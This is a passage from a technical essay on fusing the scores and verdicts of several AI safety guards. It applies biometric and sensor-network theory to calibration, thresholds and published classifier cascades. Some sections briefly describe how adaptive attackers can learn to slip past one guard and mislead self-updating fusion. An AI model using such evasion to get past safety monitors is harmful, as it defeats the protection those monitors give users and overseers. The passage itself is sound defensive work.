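The plain sum is no longer the best rule when the guards are unequal. If the second guard is much weaker, with its harmful scores centred on 1 instead of 3, the log ratio weights the first score three times as heavily as the second, and the pair misses 20% of harmful prompts at a false-block rate of 1%. With equal weights the pair misses 31%, more than the 25% that the stronger guard misses alone. Daugman's warning about adding a weak test to a strong one therefore also applies to plain sums, but with the right weights the weak guard always helps a little.

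The designer has to estimate the two distributions. *Likelihood ratio based biometric score fusion* (2008) did this with Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted combinations of bell curves. This approach handles scores on arbitrary scales, scores that take only a few discrete values, correlated matchers and samples of varying quality. It performed consistently well on three multibiometric databases. But the Neyman–Pearson guarantee covers only the distributions that the designer has. For guards, the numerator of the ratio is the less reliable part, because it is estimated from attacks that somebody has already collected.

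### Deriving the product and sum rules

Some classifiers output probabilities instead of arbitrary scores. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, derived the common rules for combining such probabilities from a single starting point. Let P(c) be the prior probability of class c, and P(c | xᵢ) the probability that classifier i assigns to it after seeing a measurement xᵢ. By Bayes' theorem,

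P(c | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(c) × p(x₁, …, xₙ | c)

If the measurements are conditionally independent, the last term splits into p(x₁ | c) × … × p(xₙ | c). Each of these factors is proportional to P(c | xᵢ) / P(c), again by Bayes' theorem. This gives the product rule, which chooses the class with the largest value of

P(c)¹⁻ⁿ × P(c | x₁) × … × P(c | xₙ)

A guard has only two classes, and for two classes the rule is simpler in logits. If pᵢ is guard i's probability of harm and π the prior probability of harm, then

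logit(fused probability) = logit(p₁) + … + logit(pₙ) − (n − 1) logit(π)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Since logit(pᵢ) − logit(π) is the log likelihood ratio for guard i, the product rule is the likelihood ratio rule for independent detectors, written in probabilities.

The sum rule needs a further assumption, that no classifier learns much from its measurement. Kittler and colleagues wrote P(c | xᵢ) = P(c)(1 + δᵢ), with δᵢ much smaller than 1. The expression for the product rule then becomes P(c)(1 + δ₁) … (1 + δₙ). Multiplying this out and dropping every term that contains two or more δs leaves P(c)(1 + δ₁ + … + δₙ), which equals

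(1 − n) P(c) + P(c | x₁) + … + P(c | xₙ)

With equal priors the first term is the same for every class, and the rule amounts to averaging the probabilities.

Kittler and colleagues conceded that this second assumption is unrealistic in most applications. It is far from true for guards. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a guard that raises the probability of harm to only 1% produces a δ of 99. Averaging guards' probabilities therefore needs a justification other than this derivation.

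The minimum rule approximates the product of the classifiers' probabilities by its upper bound, since a product of probabilities is never larger than the smallest of them. The maximum rule likewise approximates their average by its upper bound, the largest probability. The median rule replaces the average with the median, and majority voting rounds each classifier's output to a vote before adding.

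The derivation also assumes that each classifier uses a different kind of measurement, such as a face image for one and a voice recording for another. Kittler and colleagues set aside the case in which all classifiers use the same representation and each estimates the same probability. Many text guards are closer to that case. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts have equal priors, and two guards each give the same prompt a 90% probability of harm. The product rule treats these scores as separate pieces of evidence and gives 98.8%. If they are two estimates of the same probability, the combined score should stay near 90%, and averaging gives 90%.

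### The veto of a near-zero score

Kittler and colleagues called the product a "severe" rule because one classifier can rule out a class by giving it a probability close to zero. Suppose two of three guards output a 99% probability of harm and the third outputs 0.001%. With equal priors, the product rule adds their logits (4.6, 4.6 and −11.5) to get −2.3, which corresponds to a 9% probability of harm. A system with a 50% threshold therefore admits the prompt. The average of the three probabilities is 66%, so a system that averages them blocks the prompt at the same threshold.

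Under averaging, a single guard can lower the result by at most one third here, whatever score it reports. The product rule has no such limit, so a guard that reports exactly zero overrides any amount of evidence from the others. Likewise, one guard that reports certain harm can block a prompt that every other guard rates as harmless.

With two guards, equal priors and a threshold of one half, the sum and product rules always give the same decision, because p₁ + p₂ > 1 exactly when p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). They can disagree when there are three or more guards, or when the threshold moves away from one half, as it does in any guard with a tight limit on false blocks.

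### Kittler's two experiments

Kittler and colleagues compared the rules on two tasks. In the first, a system checked the identities of 37 people from a frontal face image, a face profile and a voice recording. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at Daugman's crossover point. In the second, they trained four classifiers on 18,468 handwritten digits from addresses on US mail and tested them on 2,213 others.

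| | Identity check: equal error rate | Digits: share misread |
|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 1.4% (voice) | 5.2% |
| Worst single classifier | 12.2% (frontal face) | 9.2% |
| Sum | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Median | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Majority vote | – | 2.0% |
| Product | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| Minimum | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Maximum | 12.2% | 6.1% |

The sum rule relies on the least believable assumptions, but it came first on one task and a close second on the other. The identity results are weak evidence, however, because one rejected person out of 37 is 2.7%, which is more than the gap between 0.7% and 1.4%.

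The digit results are much firmer. The product rule misread about 339 digits and the sum rule 43, because under the product rule a zero from any one classifier vetoes a digit. For one image of a zero, three classifiers gave the correct digit probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00, but the fourth gave it 0.00, so the product was zero. One classifier also assigned zero to all ten digits whenever an image matched none of its stored shapes, which made all ten products zero and left the product rule no way to choose between them. The product and minimum rules both did worse than the worst single classifier.

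The maximum rule has a different weakness, which is that one overconfident classifier or guard can dominate it. Its accuracy on digits was 93.93%, exactly the same as that of one of the four classifiers, a Gaussian model. In the sample outputs that Kittler and colleagues printed, that model nearly always produced a probability close to 1. If it did so throughout, it would usually have supplied the maximum, and the other three would have had little influence.

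### Why averaging tolerates errors

Kittler and colleagues explained the sum rule's success by asking what happens when the probabilities are slightly wrong. Suppose classifier i reports Pᵢ + eᵢ instead of the true probability Pᵢ. To a first approximation, the errors multiply the product by

1 + e₁/P₁ + … + eₙ/Pₙ

and the sum of probabilities by

1 + (e₁ + … + eₙ) / (P₁ + … + Pₙ)

The product rule effectively divides each error by the probability it affects. Because probabilities are below 1, this amplifies every error, and greatly amplifies errors in small probabilities. The sum rule effectively divides the errors by the total of all the probabilities, which is usually more than 1 for the most likely class, so the errors shrink.

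For example, suppose the true probabilities of harm for three guards are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.02, but the third guard reports 0.01. The product falls by half, while the sum falls by only about half a percent, from 1.82 to 1.81. Kittler, Hojjatoleslami and Windeatt (1997), in *Weighting Factors in Multiple Expert Fusion*, found that weighted averages damp errors in the same way.

The analysis assumes that errors are small compared with the probabilities, but the zeros in the digit experiment were the largest errors possible. It also considers each class's total separately, although the decision depends on how the totals compare. Kittler and colleagues offered it only as a plausible explanation.

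Averaging probabilities nearly erases the differences between extreme scores, a drawback that neither experiment could have shown. When a guard's estimated probability of harm rises from 99% to 99.99%, the odds of harm rise about a hundredfold, but the sum of probabilities grows by less than 0.01. If a system may block only 1 benign prompt in 1,000, its threshold often lies in this range, where summing logits separates cases that summing probabilities barely distinguishes. However, averaging probabilities limits the damage when an extreme score is wrong.

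### Putting scores on a common scale

Most biometric matchers output scores rather than probabilities. One counts matching ridge points, and another measures the distance between two faces, where a lower number means a better match. Jain, Nandakumar and Ross (2005), in *Score normalization in multimodal biometric systems*, pointed out that Kittler's framework applies only when each output is the probability that the user is genuine. Designers therefore convert the scores to a common scale, a step called normalisation, before combining them.

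Skipping this step can remove most of the benefit of fusion. If the second guard in the worked example outputs the same scores multiplied by ten, a plain sum gives it ten times the weight of the first. The pair then misses 17% of harmful prompts instead of 2.8%, even though each guard is as accurate as before.

Three methods are common, where s is the raw score:

- Min–max normalisation computes (s − min) / (max − min), which maps the observed scores onto the range from 0 to 1.
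- Z-score normalisation computes (s − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a reference set of scores.
- Tanh normalisation passes the score through an S-shaped curve, with robust estimates of the mean and spread, so that extreme values have little influence.

Jain, Nandakumar and Ross tested face, fingerprint and hand-shape scores for 100 users and found that a simple sum after any of these three normalization methods did better than the other combinations they tried. They also found that min–max and z-score are sensitive to outliers. If one score is 1,000 and the rest lie between 0 and 10, min–max puts the rest in the bottom hundredth of the scale.

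Scores mapped to the same range can still mean different things. Ross and Jain (2003), in *Information fusion in biometrics*, mapped the scores of three matchers to the range from 0 to 100 and averaged them with equal weights. For face and fingerprint, a threshold of 47 accepted 93% of genuine attempts and 0.01% of impostors. For face and hand shape, even a threshold of 72 accepted 37% of impostors. Using one pair's threshold for the other would have made the system nearly useless.

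### NIST's comparison of eight techniques

Many early fusion studies had a hundred users or fewer, too few to measure rare errors. NIST's *Studies of Biometric Fusion* used face and fingerprint records that police had collected from about 187,000 people. For 64,867 of them, NIST had a second set of records to compare with the first. The other 122,000 served as impostors. Three fingerprint matchers and three face matchers supplied the scores. The main measure was the false reject rate when 1 impostor in 10,000 gets in. At that setting, matching a single fingerprint wrongly rejected 0.5% to 7% of genuine users, and matching a face image rejected 22% to 28%.

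The gain depended mostly on what the researchers combined. Relative to the better of the two inputs, adding a face to one fingerprint cut false rejects by 64% to 85%, and using two different fingers cut them by 48% to 90%. Running two different matchers on the same fingerprint cut them by only 8% to 33%, and running two on the same face image cut them by 10% to 13%. Several guards reading one prompt are much more like two matchers reading the same image than like a system that combines a face with a fingerprint or uses two fingers.

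A companion report, Ulery, Fellner and colleagues (2006), *Evaluation of Selected Biometric Fusion Techniques*, compares the eight rules. Here the "FAR" of a score is the share of impostors who would score at least as high, so a low value means a strong match:

| Technique | Data needed for tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Product of likelihood ratios | Genuine and impostor scores | Consistently the best |
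| Logistic regression | Genuine and impostor scores | Consistently near the top |
| Weighted sum with tuned weights | Genuine and impostor scores, paired across matchers | Consistently near the top |
| Product of FARs | Impostor scores only | Consistently near the top |
| Maximum of FARs | Impostor scores only | Usually near the top |
| Plain sum of z-scores | A small sample of impostor scores | Inconsistent |
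| Plain sum of raw scores | None | Inconsistent, often bad |
| Minimum of FARs | Impostor scores only | Consistently poor |

The choice of technique hardly mattered for two fingers scored by the same matcher. It mattered most for a face combined with a fingerprint, whose scores had very different distributions. Ulery and colleagues credited the success of the best methods to "painstaking normalization", after which fusion is just adding or multiplying. Converting scores to likelihood ratios improved one face matcher even without fusion. That matcher gave its lowest possible score to a noticeable cluster of genuine users, so the lowest score was weaker evidence of an impostor than it appeared. A guard that returns zero whenever it fails to process a prompt would have the same fault, and converting its scores to likelihood ratios would fix it.

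The product of FARs may be the most useful of these results for guard developers, because it needs data from only one class. In biometrics that class is impostors, since comparing any two strangers gives an impostor score. Guard developers would use benign traffic instead. For each guard, they would find the share of benign traffic that scores at least as high as the prompt, then multiply these shares and block the prompt if the product is small enough. In the worked example, this rule misses about 3.5% of harmful prompts, close to the optimal 2.8%, and needs no harmful examples for tuning.

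Another NIST result, the strong performance of the maximum of FARs, carries over less directly to guards. This rule accepts people only if every matcher finds a strong enough match, so it is the biometric AND, which corresponds to block-on-any. (NIST's main report calls it OR, but the companion report labels it correctly.) It did well because NIST held the false accept rate fixed. If impostors' scores are independent, two matchers under AND can each admit 1 impostor in 100 while the pair admits only 1 in 10,000, so their thresholds can be lenient enough to rarely reject a genuine user. Under OR, each matcher can admit only about 1 in 20,000 for the same overall rate. Guard developers usually cap false blocks instead, which favors block-on-all because each guard can then flag content more readily, as in the two-guard example.

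Labeling errors also limited how accurately NIST could measure performance. In 33 of the genuine pairs (0.05%), some or all of the records were mixed up with someone else's or were in the wrong finger positions. The best combinations of fingers had so few errors that these faulty labels accounted for most of them. Tests of guards can reach this limit at higher error rates, since people disagree about whether a prompt is harmful far more often than about whose finger made a print.

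### Whether guards' scores are fit to combine

A guard's probabilities are well calibrated if, among the items to which it gives an 80% probability of harm, about 80% are harmful. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. After predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, this is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of items in the bin.

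Calibration matters little for a guard that works alone, because the developer can set the threshold wherever the error rates are acceptable. But when guards' scores are summed, miscalibration changes how much weight each guard gets. If one of the two guards in the worked example outputs logits three times as large as its evidence justifies, it gets three times its proper weight, and the pair misses 7% of harmful prompts instead of 2.8%.

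Guards built from language models are often overconfident. Such a guard usually answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and its probability comes from the model's logits for those two words. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on twelve datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. The error also varied widely between datasets. For the first Llama Guard, it was 9% on one set of prompts and 68% on another. Fusion depends on both accuracy and calibration, and a guard can be accurate but poorly calibrated. On prompts that contained jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

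Newer guards still have this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers in its comparison but had less reliable confidence scores. The best-calibrated guard, LLaDA-Guard, had an average error of 8.75%. Qwen3Guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence at a substantially higher rate than LLaDA-Guard. Such confident errors do the most damage when scores are combined by a product or a sum of logits.

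If a guard is overconfident by a roughly constant factor, a simple fix is temperature scaling, which divides all its logits by one number that the developer chooses using labelled data. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), this lowered calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5% for a guard that outputs only a label.

The same study found no such remedy for a guard that reasons before giving its verdict. The reasoning had already settled the verdict by the time the guard gave it, and 99.8% of its scores were pinned at 0 or 1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Such scores are effectively yes-or-no verdicts. Adding their logits to those of a finer score brings back the veto, because the pinned guard decides nearly every case.

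Some guards do not output a probability. To put several guards on one scale, *Trust The Typical* (2026) assigned a safety score of 0.9 to a verdict of "safe", 0.1 to "unsafe" and 0.05 to certain named violations, and rescaled another guard's 1-to-5 severity ratings. These scores are good enough for ranking outputs, but they do not reflect how often each verdict is right. A developer who wanted to add them to another guard's scores would first have to measure that.

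Calibration also depends on how common harm is in the data. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the prompts are harmful, and it reports a 99% probability of harm, or odds of 99 to 1. In traffic where 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 101, or a probability of 1%. The change in the prior adds the same constant to every prompt's sum of logits, so changing the threshold corrects for it, but there is no such simple correction for an average of probabilities.

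A change in the benign prompts themselves is harder to deal with. If real users write prompts that raise each guard's benign scores by 0.5, the false-block rate in the worked example rises from 1% to 3.4% for a single guard but to 5.3% for the summed score, because a shift shared by all guards adds up in the sum.

Cunningham and colleagues found such differences between datasets. They set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and in production these refused 0.073% and 0.038% of traffic. Although their probe and their external classifiers had the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific questions. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal states, recommends treating calibration data as "part of the detector's security configuration" and drawing it from realistic user traffic. It also warns against judging detectors by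 AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and does not indicate protection at the low false-positive rates that services need.

### Published guards that combine scores

The best-documented gain from adding guards' scores comes from Cunningham and colleagues. With thresholds set on WildChat as before, they tested a probe, a small external classifier, another external classifier about a third the size of the first, and weighted pairs of the three. The test set was some 7,000 exchanges from paid testers whose work was not used to train the classifiers. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the probe alone, which was almost as good as the small classifier. A weighted average of the probe's and small classifier's logits did substantially better than either alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair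 takes more compute to run.

Adding logits makes this system closer to Kittler's product rule than to the sum rule, even though its formula is a sum. It therefore preserves differences between extreme scores but loses the sum rule's protection against a score that is extremely wrong. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges they used for evaluation, which biases the result upward. The bias is probably small, since there was only one weight to choose and equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier. Near-equal weights also suggest that the two logits were already on similar scales. Training the probe on soft labels from another Anthropic classifier may have helped align them.

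A second experiment used the probe to select which exchanges to send to the small classifier, and averaged their logits only for those exchanges. This was more robust than using the small classifier alone and took about a hundredth of the compute. The production system uses the same design.

In tests of the production system, paid testers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the earlier two-stage cascade, which did not add scores. This difference is weak evidence that fusion helped, because at the earlier cascade's rate the testers would have found between one and two vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts, and the new system also differed in its first stage and in the model it protected. The production system more clearly saves computation, needing about an eighth as much as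 the earlier cascade.

Google's cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses the probe's score only for routing, to decide when to call the language model, and does not add it to the language model's score. The cascade had a lower miss rate than the language model alone while calling it on fewer than 10% of prompts, and a version with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone. For routing, the probe's score only has to indicate when the probe is unsure, so it does not need to share a scale with the language model's score, as it would if the two were added.

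*Sentra-Guard* (2025) takes a weighted sum of three different quantities: a classifier's confidence, the prompt's similarity to known attacks, and the probability that a general language-inference model assigns to the prompt being harmful. It blocks the prompt when the sum reaches a threshold, and sends it to a human reviewer when the sum is near the threshold or the three components disagree. Because a similarity is not a probability, the weights must convert between scales as well as reflect how much each component is trusted. Sending disagreements to a person is sensible, because three middling scores can give the same sum as one high score and two low ones.

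The scores of *GuardNet* (2026), an ensemble of three small neural networks, separated attacks from benign prompts fairly well but were shifted relative to the default threshold. Changing the threshold alone raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. The benchmark had only 50 items, so the best threshold may not suit other prompts. Still, a developer who compared this ensemble with a single guard at default settings could easily have mistaken the effect of a poor threshold for evidence that combining does not work.

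## Weighing sensor verdicts by their reliability

Many guards return only a verdict, and some return scores too poorly calibrated to add to other guards' scores. Counting flags gives all these guards equal weight. A developer who knows how often each guard errs can do better by weighting its verdict according to its reliability. The theory for this comes from sensor networks.

In the standard problem, several sensors watch for the same event. Each reduces its measurement to one bit, "present" or "absent", and sends it to a fusion centre that sees only these bits. The designer has to decide when each sensor should report "present" and how the centre should combine the reports. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) studied the first question. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) took the sensors' decision rules as fixed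 and worked out the best way to combine their reports, which is the easier problem to start with.

### The Chair–Varshney rule

Let guard i have detection rate dᵢ (one minus its miss rate) and false-block rate fᵢ. As in voting, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by dᵢ / fᵢ, and silence multiplies them by (1 − dᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ). For conditionally independent guards, the logarithms of these factors add:

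log odds of harm = log(π / (1 − π)) + Σ log(dᵢ / fᵢ) + Σ log((1 − dᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ))

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, the first sum runs over the guards that flag, and the second over the guards that stay silent. The system blocks when the total exceeds log(cost of a false block / cost of a miss). If the two errors cost the same, that threshold is zero.

This is the same likelihood ratio rule, applied to verdicts instead of scores. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, point out that the rule is optimal only given the information that remains in the verdicts.

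Take two guards as an example. Guard A detects 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of benign ones. Guard B detects 60% and flags 5%. In natural logarithms, their verdicts carry these weights:

| | Flag | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | log(0.90 / 0.01) = 4.50 | log(0.10 / 0.99) = −2.29 |
| Guard B | log(0.60 / 0.05) = 2.48 | log(0.40 / 0.95) = −0.86 |

If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the sum starts at log(1/999) = −6.91. Two flags add 6.98, which barely outweighs it:

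| Verdicts | Odds of harm | Block if one miss is as bad as more than |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 1.08 to 1 | 0.93 false blocks |
| Only A flags | 1 to 26 | 26 false blocks |
| Only B flags | 1 to 824 | 824 false blocks |
| Neither flags | 1 to 23,500 | 23,500 false blocks |

If admitting a harmful request is as bad as blocking a benign one, the system should block only when both guards flag a request. Among a million requests, it would then admit 460 of the 1,000 harmful ones and block about 500 benign ones. That is about 960 errors, only slightly fewer than the 1,000 it would make with both guards switched off.

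Hardly any developer would weigh the errors equally, though. If a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks, the threshold on the log odds drops from 0 to −4.6. At 1,000 false blocks it drops to −6.9. The best rule changes each time:

| One miss is as bad as | Block when | Harmful requests admitted | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false block | Both flag | 460 | 500 |
| 100 false blocks | A flags | 100 | 9,990 |
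| 1,000 false blocks | Either flags | 40 | 59,440 |

In the middle row guard B has no influence at all. Its flag cannot overcome A's silence, and its silence cannot cancel A's flag.

A developer who doesn't want to specify how bad a miss is can use the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* notes, removes the need for priors and costs. But two verdicts allow only a few false-block rates, here 0.05%, 1% and 5.95%. To hit 0.5% exactly, the system would have to refuse, at random, about 47% of the requests that only A flags. That is a bad idea for a chatbot, since a user who resends a refused request will soon get it through. Adjusting the guards' own thresholds is better.

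### What weights add to a count

With two guards, weighting the verdicts can only yield one of three rules, which are to block when both guards flag an input, block when either does, or follow one guard alone. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias found that fused verdicts can outperform the most reliable sensor once there are three or more sensors (*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, 1987).

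Two equally good guards with fixed thresholds may not be enough to improve on one. If each has a false-block rate of f and a detection rate of d, block-on-all has a false-block rate of f² and block-on-any has 2f − f². Choosing between the two rules by coin toss gives an average false-block rate of f and an average detection rate of d, exactly the same as one guard alone. Three independent copies of guard A under majority voting would detect 97.2% of attacks and block 0.03% of benign requests.

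Weights matter when the guards differ in reliability. Suppose A works alongside two independent guards like B. If only A flags, the evidence favours harm by 16 to 1. If both of the others flag and A stays silent, it favours harm by 14.5 to 1. A rule that only counts flags cannot rank these two cases correctly, because A's flag alone is stronger evidence than flags from both of the others.

The gap is larger for specialised guards. A pattern filter that recognises one family of known attacks might detect only 5% of harmful requests but flag just 1 benign request in 100,000. Its flag would add 8.5, enough to raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 83% if no other guard has reported, while its silence would subtract only 0.05. A majority vote would ignore this filter's flags whenever the broader guards missed the attack, which is when those flags are most useful.

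The rates in the formula should describe the verdict as it reaches the fusion centre. Abdelkader and colleagues give the correction for a link that flips a share ε of the bits at random, which changes each rate p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The equivalent fault in a guard ensemble might be software that misreads a language model judge's answer. If this reversed 2% of guard A's verdicts, its false-block rate would rise from 1% to about 3%, and its flag would multiply the odds of harm by 30 instead of 90. When guard A times out, the system should add nothing for it, because counting the timeout as a decision not to flag would divide the odds of harm by ten.

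### Choosing the thresholds together

Chair and Varshney took each detector's error rates as fixed. In practice, a designer can often change them by moving the detector's threshold, and Tenney and Sandell studied this case. Sandell (1984), in *Sensor Correlation and Data Fusion Theory*, illustrated this kind of problem with two aircraft searching the same area for targets. The aircraft share a goal but do not communicate, because doing so could reveal them. The penalty for a mistake depends on what both aircraft decide.

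Tenney and Sandell proved that two such detectors with conditionally independent measurements should each compare their own likelihood ratio with a threshold. The two thresholds come from a pair of coupled equations, so they must be computed together.

The reason is easiest to see under block-on-any. Guard 1's flag changes the outcome only when guard 2 is silent, so guard 1 should set its threshold for those cases alone. If c is the likelihood ratio at which guard 1 should flag when working by itself, its threshold in the pair is

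t₁ = c × (1 − f₂) / m₂

When guard 2 has a low miss rate m₂, most of the requests it passes are benign, so guard 1 needs stronger evidence to flag one, and its threshold t₁ is high. Under block-on-all, guard 1's flag matters only when guard 2 has also flagged the request, and the threshold becomes c × f₂ / (1 − m₂), which is lower than c. In both cases, f₂ and m₂ depend on guard 2's threshold, which in turn depends on guard 1's.

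The two guards with a d′ of 3 from the score-fusion example show how much this is worth. Suppose harm is rare but a miss is correspondingly expensive, so that the two error rates count equally:

| Arrangement | Threshold on each score | False-block rate | Miss rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Block-on-any, each guard set as if alone | 1.50 | 12.9% | 0.4% | 13.4% |
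| Block-on-any, thresholds set jointly | 2.07 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 6.9% |

Adding a second guard at its stand-alone setting exchanges misses for false blocks and leaves their total unchanged, apart from rounding. Tuning the guards jointly nearly halves that total. The same general principle underlies Daugman's finding that a test tuned to work alone can hurt the performance of a pair.

A designer can find the joint setting by adjusting one guard's threshold at a time. If both thresholds start at 1.50, the best threshold for guard 1 is 2.38. With guard 1 at 2.38, the best threshold for guard 2 is 1.94. Guard 1 should then move to 2.14, and the adjustments continue until both thresholds settle at 2.07.

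Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* reviews this procedure for any number of sensors. No step makes performance worse, but the search can stop at a combination that no single change improves, even though changing several thresholds at once would. Tsitsiklis reports that the procedure still works well in practice and that moderate errors in the thresholds do little harm. Trying every possible fusion rule as well is feasible only for small ensembles. Viswanathan and Varshney count 168 candidate rules for four sensors and 7,581 for five, each with its own set of thresholds to optimise.

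Tsitsiklis also warns against reading a jointly tuned sensor's message as its best guess about the truth. At a threshold of 2.07, each guard in the example misses 18% of harmful requests, which looks poor compared with the 7% it would miss at its stand-alone setting. A developer who combines guards from several suppliers and keeps their default thresholds is probably using the settings in the middle row of the table.

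Sending slightly more than one bit can preserve much of the information that a yes-or-no verdict loses. Tsitsiklis cites numerical results in which sensors with four or five possible messages sometimes came very close to the performance of a system that sees all the raw data. A guard that returns a few severity levels may therefore be nearly as useful for fusion as one that returns a finely graded score, as long as the developer knows how often each level occurs for harmful and for benign requests.

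### Identical sensors with different thresholds

It seems obvious that two identical sensors should use identical thresholds. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, gives a small counterexample. In guard terms, each of two guards gives a request a reading of 1, 2 or 3. Harmful and benign requests are equally common, and the readings have these probabilities:

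| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign request | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Harmful request | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A guard can be strict and flag readings of 2 and 3, or lenient and flag only 3. With the best fusion rule for each pair, two strict guards err on 23.6% of requests and two lenient guards on 22.2%. One strict and one lenient guard, combined by the block-on-any rule, err on 21.1% (19/90), the lowest rate possible. The lenient guard never flags a benign request, so it adds detections to the strict guard's without adding false alarms.

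Tenney and Sandell had already found a case of this kind, but it relied on an unusual cost function. The function imposed an extra penalty if both detectors were wrong, which made it better for them to disagree. In Tsitsiklis's example, the only aim is to make fewer errors.

The gain is small, about one percentage point, and it shrinks as sensors are added. Tsitsiklis proved that with two hypotheses, one-bit messages and very many identical sensors, the error probability falls as fast with each added sensor under one shared threshold as under any mixture of thresholds. Viswanathan and Varshney add that in smaller networks too, sharing a threshold often reduces performance little or not at all. The shared threshold still has to be chosen correctly. When the designer caps false alarms, letting every sensor report whichever hypothesis better fits its own measurement can make the miss probability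 fall more slowly than it could, by an arbitrarily large factor.

### When observations are dependent

All these results assume conditional independence. Without it, a threshold on each sensor's likelihood ratio may no longer be the best rule, as another of Tsitsiklis's examples shows. Two sensors always receive the same reading, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and higher readings make the event more likely. If one sensor reports whether the reading is in {1, 2} and the other whether it is in {1, 3}, the fusion centre can work out the exact reading from the two bits. Two thresholds cannot distinguish all four readings, because they divide the scale into at most three parts. The second sensor's report seems senseless by itself, because it groups a low reading with a fairly high one.

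Text guards that read the same prompt are in a similar position. In principle, the best guard to add to an existing one might be one that tests for an odd property of the prompt and whose verdict is useful only in combination with the existing guard's.

Finding such rules is hard. If two sensors each have 20 possible readings and send one bit, there are 441 pairs of threshold rules but about a trillion pairs of unrestricted ones. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) showed in *On the complexity of decentralized decision making and detection problems* that, for two sensors that send one bit each, deciding whether any pair of rules achieves a given error rate is NP-complete, so no efficient method solves every instance unless P = NP.

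This is a worst-case result about designing the sensors. A developer can still tune thresholds and accept a result that may fall short of the optimum, which Tsitsiklis thought might work reasonably well. The result also doesn't make fixed verdicts hard to combine. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair–Varshney rule to correlated verdicts when the designer knows the correlations.

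### Where a guard's error rates come from

The weights are only as accurate as the false-alarm and detection rates used to compute them, and for sensors the false-alarm rate is much easier to obtain. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) explains that a sensor's false-alarm rate follows from its threshold and its noise, whereas its detection rate depends on the unknown event. In *Energy-efficient Decision Fusion for Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2018), the detection rate varies with the distance to a target whose position is unknown, so the fusion centre counts verdicts instead of weighting them.

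Guards have the same asymmetry. Small test sets give a poor estimate of a guard's false-block rate, but ordinary traffic can supply a better one. In the study by Le, Goh and Tang, GPT-5.1's results give its flag a weight of 5.3, but they include only three false alarms, so anything from about 4.2 to 6.9 is plausible. A million ordinary requests would remove nearly all of that uncertainty.

No amount of traffic can measure the detection rate in the same way, because that rate depends on what attackers send next. If guard A's detection rate were 50% instead of 90%, the weight of its flag would drop only from 4.50 to 3.91, but the weight of its silence would shrink from −2.29 to −0.68. A flag's weight therefore depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, which the developer can measure, while the weight of silence depends mostly on the detection rate, which an adaptive attacker can change.

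The damage can be severe. Suppose a developer considers a miss as bad as 500 false blocks. With the original rates, the rule is to block whenever A flags and to disregard B. Attackers then learn to phrase requests so that A catches only 5% of them, while B still catches 60%. The system now stops 5% of attacks. With correct weights it would have switched to block-on-any and stopped 62%. Instead it goes on treating A's silence as strong evidence that a request is harmless. (Sensor networks can also contain sensors under an enemy's control, but here guard A is working exactly as built.)

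As a precaution, a developer can compute the weights from a deliberately pessimistic detection rate. If the developer had assumed 50% for guard A, the rule would have been block-on-any, but it would have blocked 5.95% of benign requests instead of 1%.

A developer can also keep re-estimating the rates during operation, as Zhu, Ansari and Hou (1993) proposed for sensors in *Adaptive fusion model for distributed detection system*. Live traffic is unlabelled, however. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* works without labels by checking each detector against the fused verdict of all the others, and sorts those fused verdicts into reliable and unreliable ones. This is sensible when errors are accidental and independent. But if an attack fools every guard except one, the others will agree that the request is harmless, and the method may record the only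 correct flag as a false alarm. The guard that caught the attack would then lose weight to the guards that missed it. To avoid this, a developer needs labels from outside the ensemble, for example from human review of a sample of requests or regular tests with fresh attacks.

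## How correlated errors change what fusion gains

Most of the gains described so far depend on guards making independent errors, given a prompt's true class. Guards that read the same text, and have often learned from similar examples, rarely make independent errors. Shared errors reduce what a second guard adds, but they don't always hurt. Their effect depends on whether the guards share misses or false blocks, and on the combining rule.

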